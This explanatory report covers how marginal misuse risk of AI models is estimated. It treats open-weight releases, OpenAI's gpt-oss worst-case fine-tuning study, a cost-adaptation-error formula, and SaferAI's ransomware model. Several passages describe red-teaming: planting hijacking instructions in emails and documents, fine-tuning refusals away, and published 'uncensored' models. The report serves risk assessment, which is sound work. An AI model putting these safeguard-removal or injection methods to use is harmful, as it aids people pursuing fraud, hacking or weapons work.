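# Beyond Benchmark Scores: How Ease of Adaptation, Running Cost and Error Rates Affect an AI Model's Marginal Misuse Risk

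## Marginal risk, open weights and evaluation scores

Marginal risk is the harm that releasing an AI model adds beyond the harm people could already do with existing models and tools. Absolute risk is the total harm possible with the model, whatever else is available. AI companies, government testers and academics use both ideas when they assess misuse, meaning the deliberate use of a model for harmful purposes such as fraud, hacking or weapons work. They mostly estimate the risk from evaluation scores, which measure the share of test tasks a model completes under stated conditions. Two models with the same score can still allow different amounts of harm, because they can differ in how much each attempt costs to run, how easily someone can retrain them, and how often they give wrong answers that look right.

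Suppose a hardware shop opens in a town that already has several, and over a year burglars use its crowbars in twenty break-ins. The absolute risk is twenty break-ins. In nineteen of them, the burglar would otherwise have bought a crowbar from another shop, so the marginal risk is one. If the new shop stayed open all night or charged half as much as the others, the marginal risk would rise even though its crowbars were no better than theirs.

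### Compared with what?

Marginal risk depends on the baseline, which is the situation the assessor compares the release with. For example, a model that writes persuasive scam emails in Hungarian adds a lot of risk compared with a world without AI, where a foreign scammer would need a Hungarian speaker. It adds less if the baseline includes web search, because scammers can already find old scam letters to copy. If three freely downloadable models already write equally good Hungarian, the new one adds almost nothing. It would add some risk if the only equally good models belonged to companies that refuse such requests and ban the accounts that make them.

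Researchers use all of these baselines. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from a world without language models, estimates each step of a scenario from historical frequencies, past incidents and expert judgment, and counts whatever language models add as the marginal risk. Trials with human participants usually compare a model with web search, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The same paper suggests comparing a model with other available language models when its developer is deciding whether to release it. OpenAI compared its gpt-oss models with other models in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). An assessor can also compare an open release with a closed one, but people get round the safeguards of closed models too. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor,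 Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends checking how well those safeguards work before assuming that the closed release is safer.

When marginal risk is measured against existing models, every release raises the baseline. A developer can truthfully report a small increase each time while the total risk climbs, a problem also raised in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds that it is unclear whether the baseline should include a company's own earlier models or only its competitors', and whether it should include models that competitors will probably release soon. Including those future models would let each company excuse its own recklessness by pointing to the recklessness it expects from the others. The same paper recommends reporting the increase in absolute numbers rather than as a percentage, because a 5% rise in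 deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### Open and closed weights

A language model consists mainly of its weights, a large set of numbers that training adjusts. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on computers it controls, and users send requests over the internet. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model.

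Open weights are less than open source, since developers usually withhold the training data and much of the training code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information required by the standard definition of open-source AI. Openness therefore comes in degrees, and *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) treats datasets, code and weights as components that a developer can share or withhold separately. The weights matter most for misuse, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places the critical boundary at their public release.

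Once others have downloaded a model's weights, the developer loses most of its control over how the model is used. The developer of a closed model can monitor requests, close accounts, add filters or withdraw the model, but none of these measures affects a copy on somebody else's machine. The developer can ask download sites to remove the weights, but existing copies survive and users can share them directly, as Kapoor and colleagues explain. Formal limits on who may have the weights are also hard to enforce. Meta restricted access to the weights of LLaMA 1, but they leaked in March 2023.

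The developer also does not see what people do with an open model. Some people run it on their own hardware and some on rented cloud machines. Others use a company that specialises in hosting models, which knows which model is running and might help to watch for abuse. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) add that developers cannot trace misuse back to its source, and that a fix for a flaw reaches only those users who choose to install it. Some safeguards are also separate from the weights. A commercial chatbot may have a content filter and usage logs, and a person who downloads only the weights gets neither.

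Release is the last decision that the developer of an open model controls, so the assessment before it has to cover what the model could become after other people retrain it. Tse and colleagues conclude that open models should trigger extra caution at lower test scores than closed ones.

### What testers measure

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are automated tests in which a model attempts a fixed set of tasks and software marks the results. CTF-Archive, a benchmark from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), contains 285 difficult hacking puzzles. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the open-weight model GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of the puzzles and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 solved 70.5%.

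In red-teaming, experts play the attacker and keep changing their approach until something works, which can reveal weaknesses that a fixed test misses. CAISI, which has automated part of this work, tried to hijack GLM-5.2 by planting instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents that the model had to read. None of the publicly known attacks succeeded. When CAISI's software instead searched for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open models but not as long as the American closed ones.

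Trials with people measure uplift, which is how much access to the model improves a person's performance. One group gets the model, another gets only web search or some other baseline, and the researchers compare the results. This is the closest of the three to marginal risk, since a model can contain a fact without explaining it in a way a novice understands.

A score from any of these methods applies only to the conditions of the test. CAISI reports that it ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 on its own servers and used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for the mathematics tests. Without that prompt, the mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower. CAISI ran GPT-5.5 with some of OpenAI's safeguards switched off, so the 70.5% measures what the model can do, which may be more than a member of the public could get from it. It calls its results on GLM-5.2's safeguards a lower bound on how easily people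 could misuse the model, because it tested only prompting, and anyone who hosts the model can bypass the safeguards.

Token budgets also affect scores (a token is a unit of text, about three quarters of an English word). In an evaluation of another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI set a budget of one million weighted tokens for the hacking puzzles and half that for a standard programming test. CAISI attributes the comparatively low scores it measured on the programming test partly to the budget.

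Even with every condition stated, a score of 40% doesn't show how the model failed the other 60% of the time. A user can keep trying if the failures are obvious and another try is cheap, but if the failures look like successes, a user who cannot check the answers may end up worse off than without the model.

### Six steps for judging marginal risk

By early 2024 researchers were reaching quite different conclusions about open models, often because they had looked at different parts of the problem. Kapoor and colleagues proposed that any analysis of a misuse should go through six steps:

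1. Identify the threat: the misuse, how it would happen, who would do it and with what resources. A lone hacker works differently from a state agency.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them, both technical (spam filters) and legal (laws against distributing certain images).
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the existing risk, given the existing defences. An AI-written phishing email still has to get past the spam filter.
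5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against whatever is new, perhaps with the help of the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve and how far the cost of running them will fall.

They judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws automatically. Attackers already had such tools, defenders had them too, and there was no known case of malicious users succeeding at this with open models. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexualised images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but open image models could be fine-tuned (trained further) on one particular person, non-experts could then use the result, and many of the models ran on a phone or a laptop. Much of the added harm therefore came from ease of adaptation and low running cost, which a benchmark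 of image quality would not have measured.

The authors then checked seven earlier studies, one for each of seven kinds of misuse from phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They said the six studies were not necessarily wrong, but did not on their own show that open models had increased the risk to society. They did not conclude that the risk was small.

Some of it is also out of date. The low rating for automated flaw-finding assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. In October 2026 *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. This task differs somewhat from finding flaws, but the result casts doubt on the assumption. *Open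 Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that most organisations still do not take even the first step of listing misuse scenarios systematically.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) said in *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* that quantifying marginal risks and benefits would be "extremely difficult" even with a perfect forecast of how models will perform. The agency recommended monitoring instead, with the best closed models as an early warning, because open models would probably match them within months or years.

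### How far open models trail closed ones

The baseline depends heavily on how many months it takes. Organisations that answered NTIA's request for comments gave estimates from about six months to a year and a half, and several declined to guess.

The latest estimate comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched each leading open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier, because the gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Raschka adds that developers may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

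Other estimates of the gap range from about four to ten months, and much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months for the first part of 2026, and Mozilla found 4.4 months using data on the length of tasks that models can complete. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, looked two months behind on the tests its developer chose to report but eight months behind on CAISI's tests, some of which are not public.

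CAISI calculates its figure by assigning each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The model's chance of solving the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ converts any number into a probability and gives one half when ability equals difficulty. Fitting this formula to all the results at once gives each model a single rating. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were roughly thirteen times DeepSeek's.

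WeirdML's *how far behind are open models* finds the same split across seventeen tests, with open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The WeirdML team suspects that developers of open models let test questions slip into the training data, or train with the tests in mind. Scores can also be biased downward, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose faults can lower the results. Hosting faults cannot explain CAISI's eight-month figure, because CAISI ran the model on machines it had set up itself. For misuse, the longer figures are probably the better guide, since an attacker's problem is unlikely to resemble a published test question. For hacking, Barry puts the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

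An open model that matches the closed models of six months ago gives little extra capability to someone who could already use those models freely, but more to someone whose requests they refused or whose account the developer had shut down. Its marginal risk relative to other open models depends on how far it is ahead of the previous leader and how soon a rival would have released something as good.

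## OpenAI's gpt-oss study and the factors it left out

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, five of its researchers, including Eric Wallace and Olivia Watkins, tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. Developers of earlier open models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had estimated possible harms from how often the model, as released, refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates are a poor guide to the risks of a model that anyone can retrain. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the OpenAI team retrained gpt-oss for hacking and for the biology relevant to weapons, compared it with other models and concluded that releasing it would add little risk. The team acknowledged that its comparison ignored how easily people can fine-tune or run a model and how often it hallucinates,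 or presents false statements as fact.

Both models are long out of date. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, and open models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro are far ahead of everything in the study. The study's scores date from the summer of 2025, and it is now useful mainly for its method, in which the developer acts as an attacker before release and measures how capable the model could become.

### The assumed attacker

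OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous ability under its policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. A model counts as "High" when it significantly increases existing ways of causing severe harm. In biology, this means giving novices enough help to create a known biological threat. OpenAI left self-improvement out of the gpt-oss study because the model was not close to High in that category and a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

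The imagined attacker has technical skill, can collect specialist training data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. The attacker also has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well, but cannot build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the training of the larger model at 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At two dollars an hour, that would cost about $4 million, so a seven-figure budget might have paid for the run itself. The expertise and all the experiments that come before a successful run are presumably harder to obtain.

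OpenAI simulated this attacker using its own training system, which few real attackers could match. It did not consider anyone with more money. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models and reviewed the study's method for OpenAI, gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model and then publishes the new weights for others to build on. Such a company might have no bad intentions.

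The team called its approach malicious fine-tuning. One form removes the model's refusals, and the other raises its ability in a dangerous field. The person who misuses a retrained model doesn't have to be the one who retrained it. People had already published "uncensored" versions of many open models, and a novice can download one.

For comparison, the team used OpenAI's closed model o3 and three leading open models, all Chinese: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The last two were released during the study. In the biology tests, the team used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what a determined attacker might get from the public version by evading its safeguards. It also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product apparently built on DeepSeek R1, to see how much web browsing might improve a competing open model.

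### What the retrained model could do

After further training to remove its refusals, the model refused close to 0% of unsafe requests and kept almost all of its general ability on tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

For biology, the team also trained the model on specialist material and taught it to use a web browser. The team then ran four tests of its own.

| Test | What the model has to do | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against the open models | Against human experts |
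|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | No clear difference from any of the three | Above |
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to find in print | About level with Kimi K2 | Below the experts' most common answers |
| ProtocolQA | Find the error in a published laboratory procedure | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 | Below |
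| TroubleshootingBench | Find the error in an unpublished laboratory procedure | Clearly above all three | Below |

The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on Tacit Knowledge and scored lower on the other three tests. Much of its improvement over the released model came from no longer refusing to answer. On Gryphon Free Response, the released model scored zero because it refused, while the fine-tuned model scored higher than the experts. The fine-tuned model was still weak at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after the team added training material for that task. Asking several copies of the model the same question and taking the most common answer did not help either.

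TroubleshootingBench deserves more attention than the other benchmarks. Scientists with PhDs wrote down procedures they had used themselves that could not be found online, then introduced a mistake and described what went wrong, so leaked answers cannot explain the results. Both the original gpt-oss and the fine-tuned version did significantly better than the open rivals, which counts against the claim that gpt-oss added little new capability. Part of the lead may come from browsing, since the team did not give the rivals the same tools. All the models still scored below 36.4%, the 80th percentile for human experts.

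SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing and about the same as o3. SecureBio also had experts question the models by hand and set them longer design tasks. But OpenAI reports in the model card that, across all of this work, SecureBio found that gpt-oss was less reliable than o3 and answered in less depth. SecureBio finished before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, so it could not test them.

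The hacking results were different. The team trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. On a separate set of professional-level puzzles, the training raised the model's score by less than the margin of error, leaving it 3 points behind o3. These scores are generous in one respect, because OpenAI counted a puzzle as solved if the model was likely to succeed at least once in twelve attempts, whatever the attempts cost. The team also estimated how many more attempts the model would need to reach a much higher score, which bears on running cost.

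The gain was small partly because the original model never refused in the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Web browsing, the other big help in biology, was nearly useless here. The model ignored the browser in 74% of cases and found something helpful with it in only 4%. It mostly failed because it wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools, abandoned promising approaches or gave up and guessed. More hacking practice does not fix these general weaknesses, and none of the other methods the team tried added more than four points.

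The last test used five cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an attack takes many connected steps. Every model scored 0% without help. The study reports some success with hints, but according to the model card, no model solved any scenario even then. The difference may be because the team tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, while the card covers the released one. Either way, gpt-oss could not carry out a whole attack alone, and a human professional could probably have completed all five ranges.

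### From scores to a judgement about risk

OpenAI drew two conclusions from these results, one about absolute risk and one about marginal risk.

OpenAI's argument about absolute risk depends on its earlier judgement that o3 was below High in both fields. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was, overall, no better than o3, so OpenAI concluded that it was below High too. Outsiders cannot check the judgement of o3. METR points out that o3 had beaten the human experts on three of the four biology tests then in use, all except ProtocolQA. The judgement therefore depended heavily on that one test, which covers errors in laboratory procedures. METR asked for the criteria that separate High from the other levels. OpenAI replied that it had fixed thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them.

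METR was otherwise fairly satisfied. It made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, and believes OpenAI carried out all the urgent ones except the one about the criteria. But its review was deliberately narrow, as OpenAI wanted only suggestions it could act on within 14 working days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the published text, though it says the approval process did not change its conclusions.

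To assess marginal risk, the team compared gpt-oss with the open models that people could already download. The fine-tuned version usually scored highest, but by a small margin. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model matched or nearly matched the released version without browsing, which is the fairest comparison. The team concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing what open models could do. For hacking, the team compared gpt-oss only with o3, and gpt-oss did not surpass it. These findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

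The original abstract of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* referred to capabilities that gpt-oss "does not substantially advance". The abstract of the version for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, makes a stronger claim, concluding that the "net new harm" from the release is limited. Harm also depends on users' budgets and hardware and on whether they notice the model's errors, and the study measured none of these factors.

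### Which way the errors push

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but tested rival models as released, which overstates gpt-oss's lead and therefore its marginal risk. Suppose fine-tuning raises gpt-oss's score from 40 to 50, while a rival scores 47 as released. The measured lead is 3 points, but if the same fine-tuning would add 5 points to the rival's score, the rival is really 2 points ahead. OpenAI acknowledges that it underestimated the other open models' worst-case capabilities. An error in this direction supports a developer's case that a release adds little risk, because a small lead would probably shrink if the rivals were fine-tuned too. However, it also understates absolute risk, since the models already in circulation were more dangerous than their scores indicated.

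Using the comparison with o3 to judge marginal risk has the opposite problem, because it makes the risk look smaller than it was. The public did not have the version of o3 without refusals. Treating everything that version could do as already available ignores the people whose requests o3 refused or whose accounts OpenAI closed.

OpenAI may also have underestimated gpt-oss's worst case. The training sets were small and contained no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. The tools around the model were simple, and other researchers had got better results by letting a model divide its work among several helpers. The team also didn't restore the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. These limits lower the estimate of absolute risk. Their effect on marginal risk is harder to judge, because a more thorough effort might have improved competing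 models just as much.

Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and they could overstate or understate the danger. A model that finds the mistake in a written procedure may be of little use to a novice who makes a different mistake with a pipette, in which case the test overstates the danger. The tests understate it if the model is good at a step nobody thought to test. The uncertainty is more one-sided for hacking, where the team regards a poor score as strong evidence that a model lacks the skills to attack on its own, but does not take a good score as proof that it has them.

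Random noise does not systematically raise or lower scores, but readers can still draw biased conclusions from it. Some of the study's confidence intervals, the ranges within which the true score probably lies, were several points wide. One of SecureBio's tests had 101 questions. If a model answers each question once and gets half of them right, the 95% interval extends almost ten points either way, so the test could easily miss a real lead of 4 points. A reader who takes "no clear difference" to mean "no difference" will tend to underestimate the marginal risk. Averaging over several tests reduces the noise, so SecureBio's average difference of 3 to 5 points is better evidence than any one of its results.

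The date of the comparison also mattered. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, which it usually beat. According to the model card, the release of Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking confirmed that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art in biology. If OpenAI had released the same model a few weeks earlier, its marginal risk would probably have looked larger, although the total risk from open models would have been lower. The team recommends considering absolute risk too, in case a series of small increases adds up.

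### Fine-tuning, errors and running costs

The last reason the team gives for uncertainty in its estimate of marginal risk is that it treated "evaluation scores as the only factor", when models might also differ in "ease of fine-tuning/inference or hallucination rate" (inference means running a trained model). The team mentions these other factors in only one sentence, and does not give figures for them or say whether they would raise or lower the estimate.

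A worst-case study tends to overlook ease of fine-tuning, because almost any fine-tuning is easy for an attacker with millions of dollars and OpenAI's training system. If two models reached the same dangerous score, one after $1,000 of fine-tuning and the other after $1 million, they would look identical in this study, though far more people could afford the first. Outside reviewers noticed this gap. In response, OpenAI clarified its assumptions about attackers with few resources but, according to the model card, left cost estimates for later.

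More was known about hallucination, because OpenAI had tested both gpt-oss models on SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions, and on PersonQA, which asks for public facts about people. It compared them with o4-mini, a closed model with similar scores on general tests. None of the three could browse the web during the tests.

| Test | Result | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
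|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Correct | 16.8% | 6.7% | 23.4% |
| SimpleQA | Wrong | 78.2% | 91.4% | 75.0% |
| PersonQA | Correct | 29.8% | 15.5% | 35.6% |
| PersonQA | Wrong | 49.1% | 53.2% | 36.1% |

The rows for each test do not add up to 100% because the models sometimes gave no answer. On PersonQA, gpt-oss-120b answered 79% of the questions and got 62% of those answers wrong. The closed o4-mini answered 72% and got half of them wrong. The open model therefore answered more questions but got fewer right. OpenAI had expected the weaker results because smaller models store fewer facts.

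These rates are weak evidence of how gpt-oss would perform in dangerous laboratory work, though rates this high would be alarming there. The questions cover general knowledge, and testers choose such questions because models often get them wrong. Browsing tends to reduce hallucination, and the version that OpenAI fine-tuned for biology had a browser. The card also gives no rates for DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, the models against which gpt-oss's added risk was judged, so readers can't tell from it whether gpt-oss misled users more often than those models did.

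The model card does not list prices, but running costs were public almost at once. *GPT-OSS-120B (August 2025)*, a page on Princeton University's HAL leaderboard for AI agents, gives $0.15 for a million tokens of input and $0.60 for a million tokens of output, or about 750,000 words. The model was cheap to run, but it succeeded on only 9 to 11% of the tasks in the leaderboard's Corebench Hard test, and other models offered a better trade-off between accuracy and cost.

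The models also had modest hardware needs. The larger one, gpt-oss-120b, has 116.8 billion parameters (learned numerical weights) but uses only 5.1 billion for each token, which saves computation. OpenAI also compressed most of the parameters to about four bits each, so gpt-oss-120b fits on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and gpt-oss-20b runs on machines with as little as 16 gigabytes, as many laptops have. OpenAI advertised strong performance "at low cost" and efficient use on consumer hardware in its launch announcement, *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), published on the same day as the risk study.

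A day later the testing company Artificial Analysis, quoted by the blogger Willison (2025), ranked gpt-oss-120b below both DeepSeek R1-0528 and Qwen3 235B for general ability, but called it the most capable model that could run on a single H100. Someone who had one H100 and did not want to send requests to a hosting company therefore could not use the two higher-ranked models. That person's baseline was the best weaker model that fit on the chip, and the study did not compare gpt-oss with any such model.

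## How cost, adaptation and error enter a risk estimate

A lower-scoring model can add more risk than a higher-scoring one if people can afford many more attempts with it. Suppose someone has a budget of B dollars for a kind of misuse that they can attempt repeatedly. They spend F dollars adapting a model, perhaps by removing its refusals or training it for the task. Each attempt then costs c dollars to run and v dollars to check, and succeeds with probability p. The money left after adaptation pays for (B − F)/(c + v) attempts, so the expected number of successes is:

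p(B − F)/(c + v)

If adaptation costs more than the whole budget, the person gets no attempts at all.

Most of the cost of checking whether the model's output works is somebody's time. If a person who earns $100 an hour needs six minutes per check, the cost per check, v, is $10. Hallucination can reduce the number of successes because false statements lower p, and plausible ones also raise v because they take longer to detect.

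The average cost of one success is (c + v)/p. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this formula that leaves out the cost of checking to compare models for ordinary commercial work. For adding two-digit numbers, a correct answer cost about $0.00005 with the small open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B and $0.02 with OpenAI's o1, roughly 400 times as much. For problems from a hard mathematics competition, o1 was cheaper, at $2.85 per correct answer compared with $15.33 for Llama. Both competition figures use the cost of a human expert wherever the expert was cheaper.

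*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) includes the cost of checking reports in its formula for defenders who use AI to look for security flaws in software. The formula divides the cost of producing and validating all the reports by the number that turn out to be real. If a cheap model produces many poor reports, checking them can cost more than using the model saves.

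Marginal risk is the number of extra successes each person could expect with the new model, compared with the best existing alternative, multiplied by the number of people and the harm per success. If the new model is worse than the alternative, it adds nothing for that person, because they can keep using the alternative. The alternative doesn't have to be an AI model. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 finding that 20% of data breaches began with a software flaw, 22% with misused passwords or other credentials and 16% with phishing. A model that makes flaws cheaper to exploit adds little for a criminal who can get in more cheaply with a stolen password.

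### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A person with $10,000 can choose between an existing model and a new one that scores lower but is cheaper to adapt and run.

| | Existing model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Success chance per attempt (p) | 20% | 15% |
| Adaptation cost (F) | $2,000 | $500 |
| Running cost per attempt (c) | $40 | $2 |
| Checking cost per attempt (v) | $10 | $10 |
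| Affordable attempts | 160 | 792 |
| **Expected successes** | **32** | **119** |
| Expected successes if v is $200 | 6.7 | 7.1 |

The new model gives 87 more successes despite its lower score. If ten people each had this budget and every success caused $1,000 of harm, the marginal risk would be about $870,000.

If each check costs $200 instead, the marginal risk falls to about $4,000. An attempt costs $240 with the existing model and $202 with the new one, so the new model's lower running cost hardly matters. If a check costs more than about $307, these ten people get more successes with the existing model, so the new one adds no risk.

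The ratio between the two results, 3.7, is the product of three ratios. The new model has 0.75 times the existing model's chance of success, leaves 1.19 times as much money after adaptation, and allows 4.17 times as many attempts per dollar. When v is $200, the attempts-per-dollar ratio drops to 1.19 and the product drops to 1.06.

The new model's advantage also depends on the budget. Someone with $2,000 would spend all of it adapting the existing model and have nothing left for attempts, but could expect about 19 successes with the new one. For someone with $1 million, the difference in adaptation cost is trivial, and almost all of the new model's advantage comes from cheaper attempts.

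An attacker can choose how much to spend on adaptation. Suppose another $3,000 of training would raise the new model's success chance from 15% to 25%. The extra training would be worth buying only with a budget above $8,000, because a smaller budget would leave too little for attempts. Tse and colleagues advise developers of open models to assess a range of possible modified versions instead of one fixed model, and the formula gives a different result for each version. Once somebody publishes a modified version, F falls to almost nothing for everyone else who wants that version.

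### Where the formula breaks down

Low cost does not help if p is close to zero. At $12 an attempt, a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts costs $120,000 per success. The gpt-oss model scored 0% on OpenAI's cyber ranges, so its low price would have been of little use to anyone who wanted it to carry out a whole attack alone. But a score of zero does not prove that p is zero. A model that succeeds 10% of the time fails all of 20 independent attempts about 12% of the time.

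Attempts are often not independent. A success rate of 15% could mean that a model has a 15% chance at every task, or that it always solves 15% of the tasks and never solves the rest. Someone who makes ten attempts at one task has an 80% chance of at least one success in the first case but only a 15% chance in the second. For someone who attempts hundreds of different tasks once each, the expected number of successes is the same in both cases. Even then, the success rate may change, since one software update could make all the remaining attempts fail.

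Each attempt may also get the attacker caught. Suppose every attempt has a 2% chance of being detected, and detection ends the whole campaign. The attacker then gets at most about 50 attempts on average, however large the budget. With $10 checks, the expected number of successes is now 9.6 with the existing model and 7.5 with the new one, so the existing model, which scores higher, is more dangerous.

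Some harms allow only one try, perhaps because a failure alerts the victim or uses up materials the attacker cannot replace. The chance of success is then p, and the existing model is more dangerous in the hands of anyone who can afford to adapt it and run it once.

### When scores rank models correctly

An evaluation score is at best an estimate of p, and even a perfect estimate ranks two models correctly only under certain conditions. It does so when adaptation and each attempt cost about the same with both models, when the higher-scoring model is also cheaper, when the attacker gets only one try, or when one model almost never succeeds. Scores are also more reliable when checking is expensive, provided that adaptation takes up only a small part of the budget and checking costs about the same for both models.

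Scores are most misleading when attempts are cheap and repeatable, success is easy to recognise and failure has few consequences. In the invented example with $10 checks, the new model would match the existing one even if its success chance were only 4%. Small differences in score also matter less than large differences in cost. A model that scores 10% lower but costs 90% less per attempt, including checking, will usually produce more successes for the same money.

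In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that much of cybercrime meets these conditions. They say attempts are so cheap that failures and hallucinations do not "meaningfully constrain" a criminal who wants to make money from thousands of victims and doesn't care which ones. This is an economic argument, not a measurement. It is convincing when success is obvious, for example because a victim pays, but less so when a person has to inspect the results, because inspection takes skilled labour, which the criminal in their argument is short of.

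A developer cannot work out the size of the marginal risk from benchmark scores alone, even when the scores rank two models correctly. The developer also needs estimates of how many people would try to misuse the model, how often they would try, and how much damage each success would do.

### From benchmark results to dollars

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published two papers in December 2025 that try to make these estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* explains the method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack. For each one, they calculate the expected harm per year as:

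number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

This resembles the formula above, except that the researchers estimate the number of attempts directly instead of deriving it from a budget and costs. They divide the attack into steps that must all succeed, then multiply the steps' probabilities to get the chance of success. Each probability assumes that the previous step worked.

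After estimating all these quantities for a world without useful AI, the researchers link them to two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. For each quantity, they choose tasks of increasing difficulty from whichever benchmark seems more relevant. Then they ask security experts what the quantity would be if a given task were the hardest one that the attackers' AI could do reliably, meaning more than nine times out of ten.

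Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range. They then discuss their reasoning and estimate again. One scenario required 50 sets of estimates from each expert, and only nine of the 43 experts SaferAI approached agreed to take part. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five security specialists, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

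Finally, a computer draws a value for each quantity from the range that one of the experts gave and multiplies the values to get a total annual loss. Repeating this many thousands of times produces a range of possible losses, some more likely than others.

This calculation has no separate term for adaptation or running costs. The *Methodology* paper prefers probabilities because a single cost figure would require converting time, money and knowledge into the same unit. Experts are supposed to consider costs when they estimate the number of attempts, but the benchmark task they are shown doesn't indicate what the AI costs to run. Murray and colleagues also assume that every attacker has full access to the AI's dangerous abilities. They could have multiplied the result by the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, but left this out because determined attackers can already get past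 most of them. Like OpenAI's gpt-oss study, the calculation therefore cannot distinguish between two models with the same benchmark results but very different adaptation costs.

### A ransomware scenario

The scenario for which human experts made estimates involves gangs of about ten people who attack small and medium-sized companies. The gangs steal a company's files, lock its computers and demand a ransom. SaferAI's estimates without AI were:

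| Quantity | Best estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 (plausibly 1 to 40) | About 700 groups and individuals who carry out ransomware attacks, narrowed down by size, target and method |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 (plausibly 75 to 500) | A compromise between 150 from staff capacity, 350 from past successes and 400 from the steady income a gang would want |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | The probabilities of the separate steps, multiplied together |
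| Damage per success | About $0.8 million | $165,000 in ransom, averaged over victims who pay and victims who don't, plus $650,000 for recovery |

Multiplying the four gives about $102 million a year. As a rough check, the researchers calculated what all ransomware gangs would collect if their members all earned as much as these. They got about $600 million, reasonably close to the $813 million victims worldwide paid in 2024.

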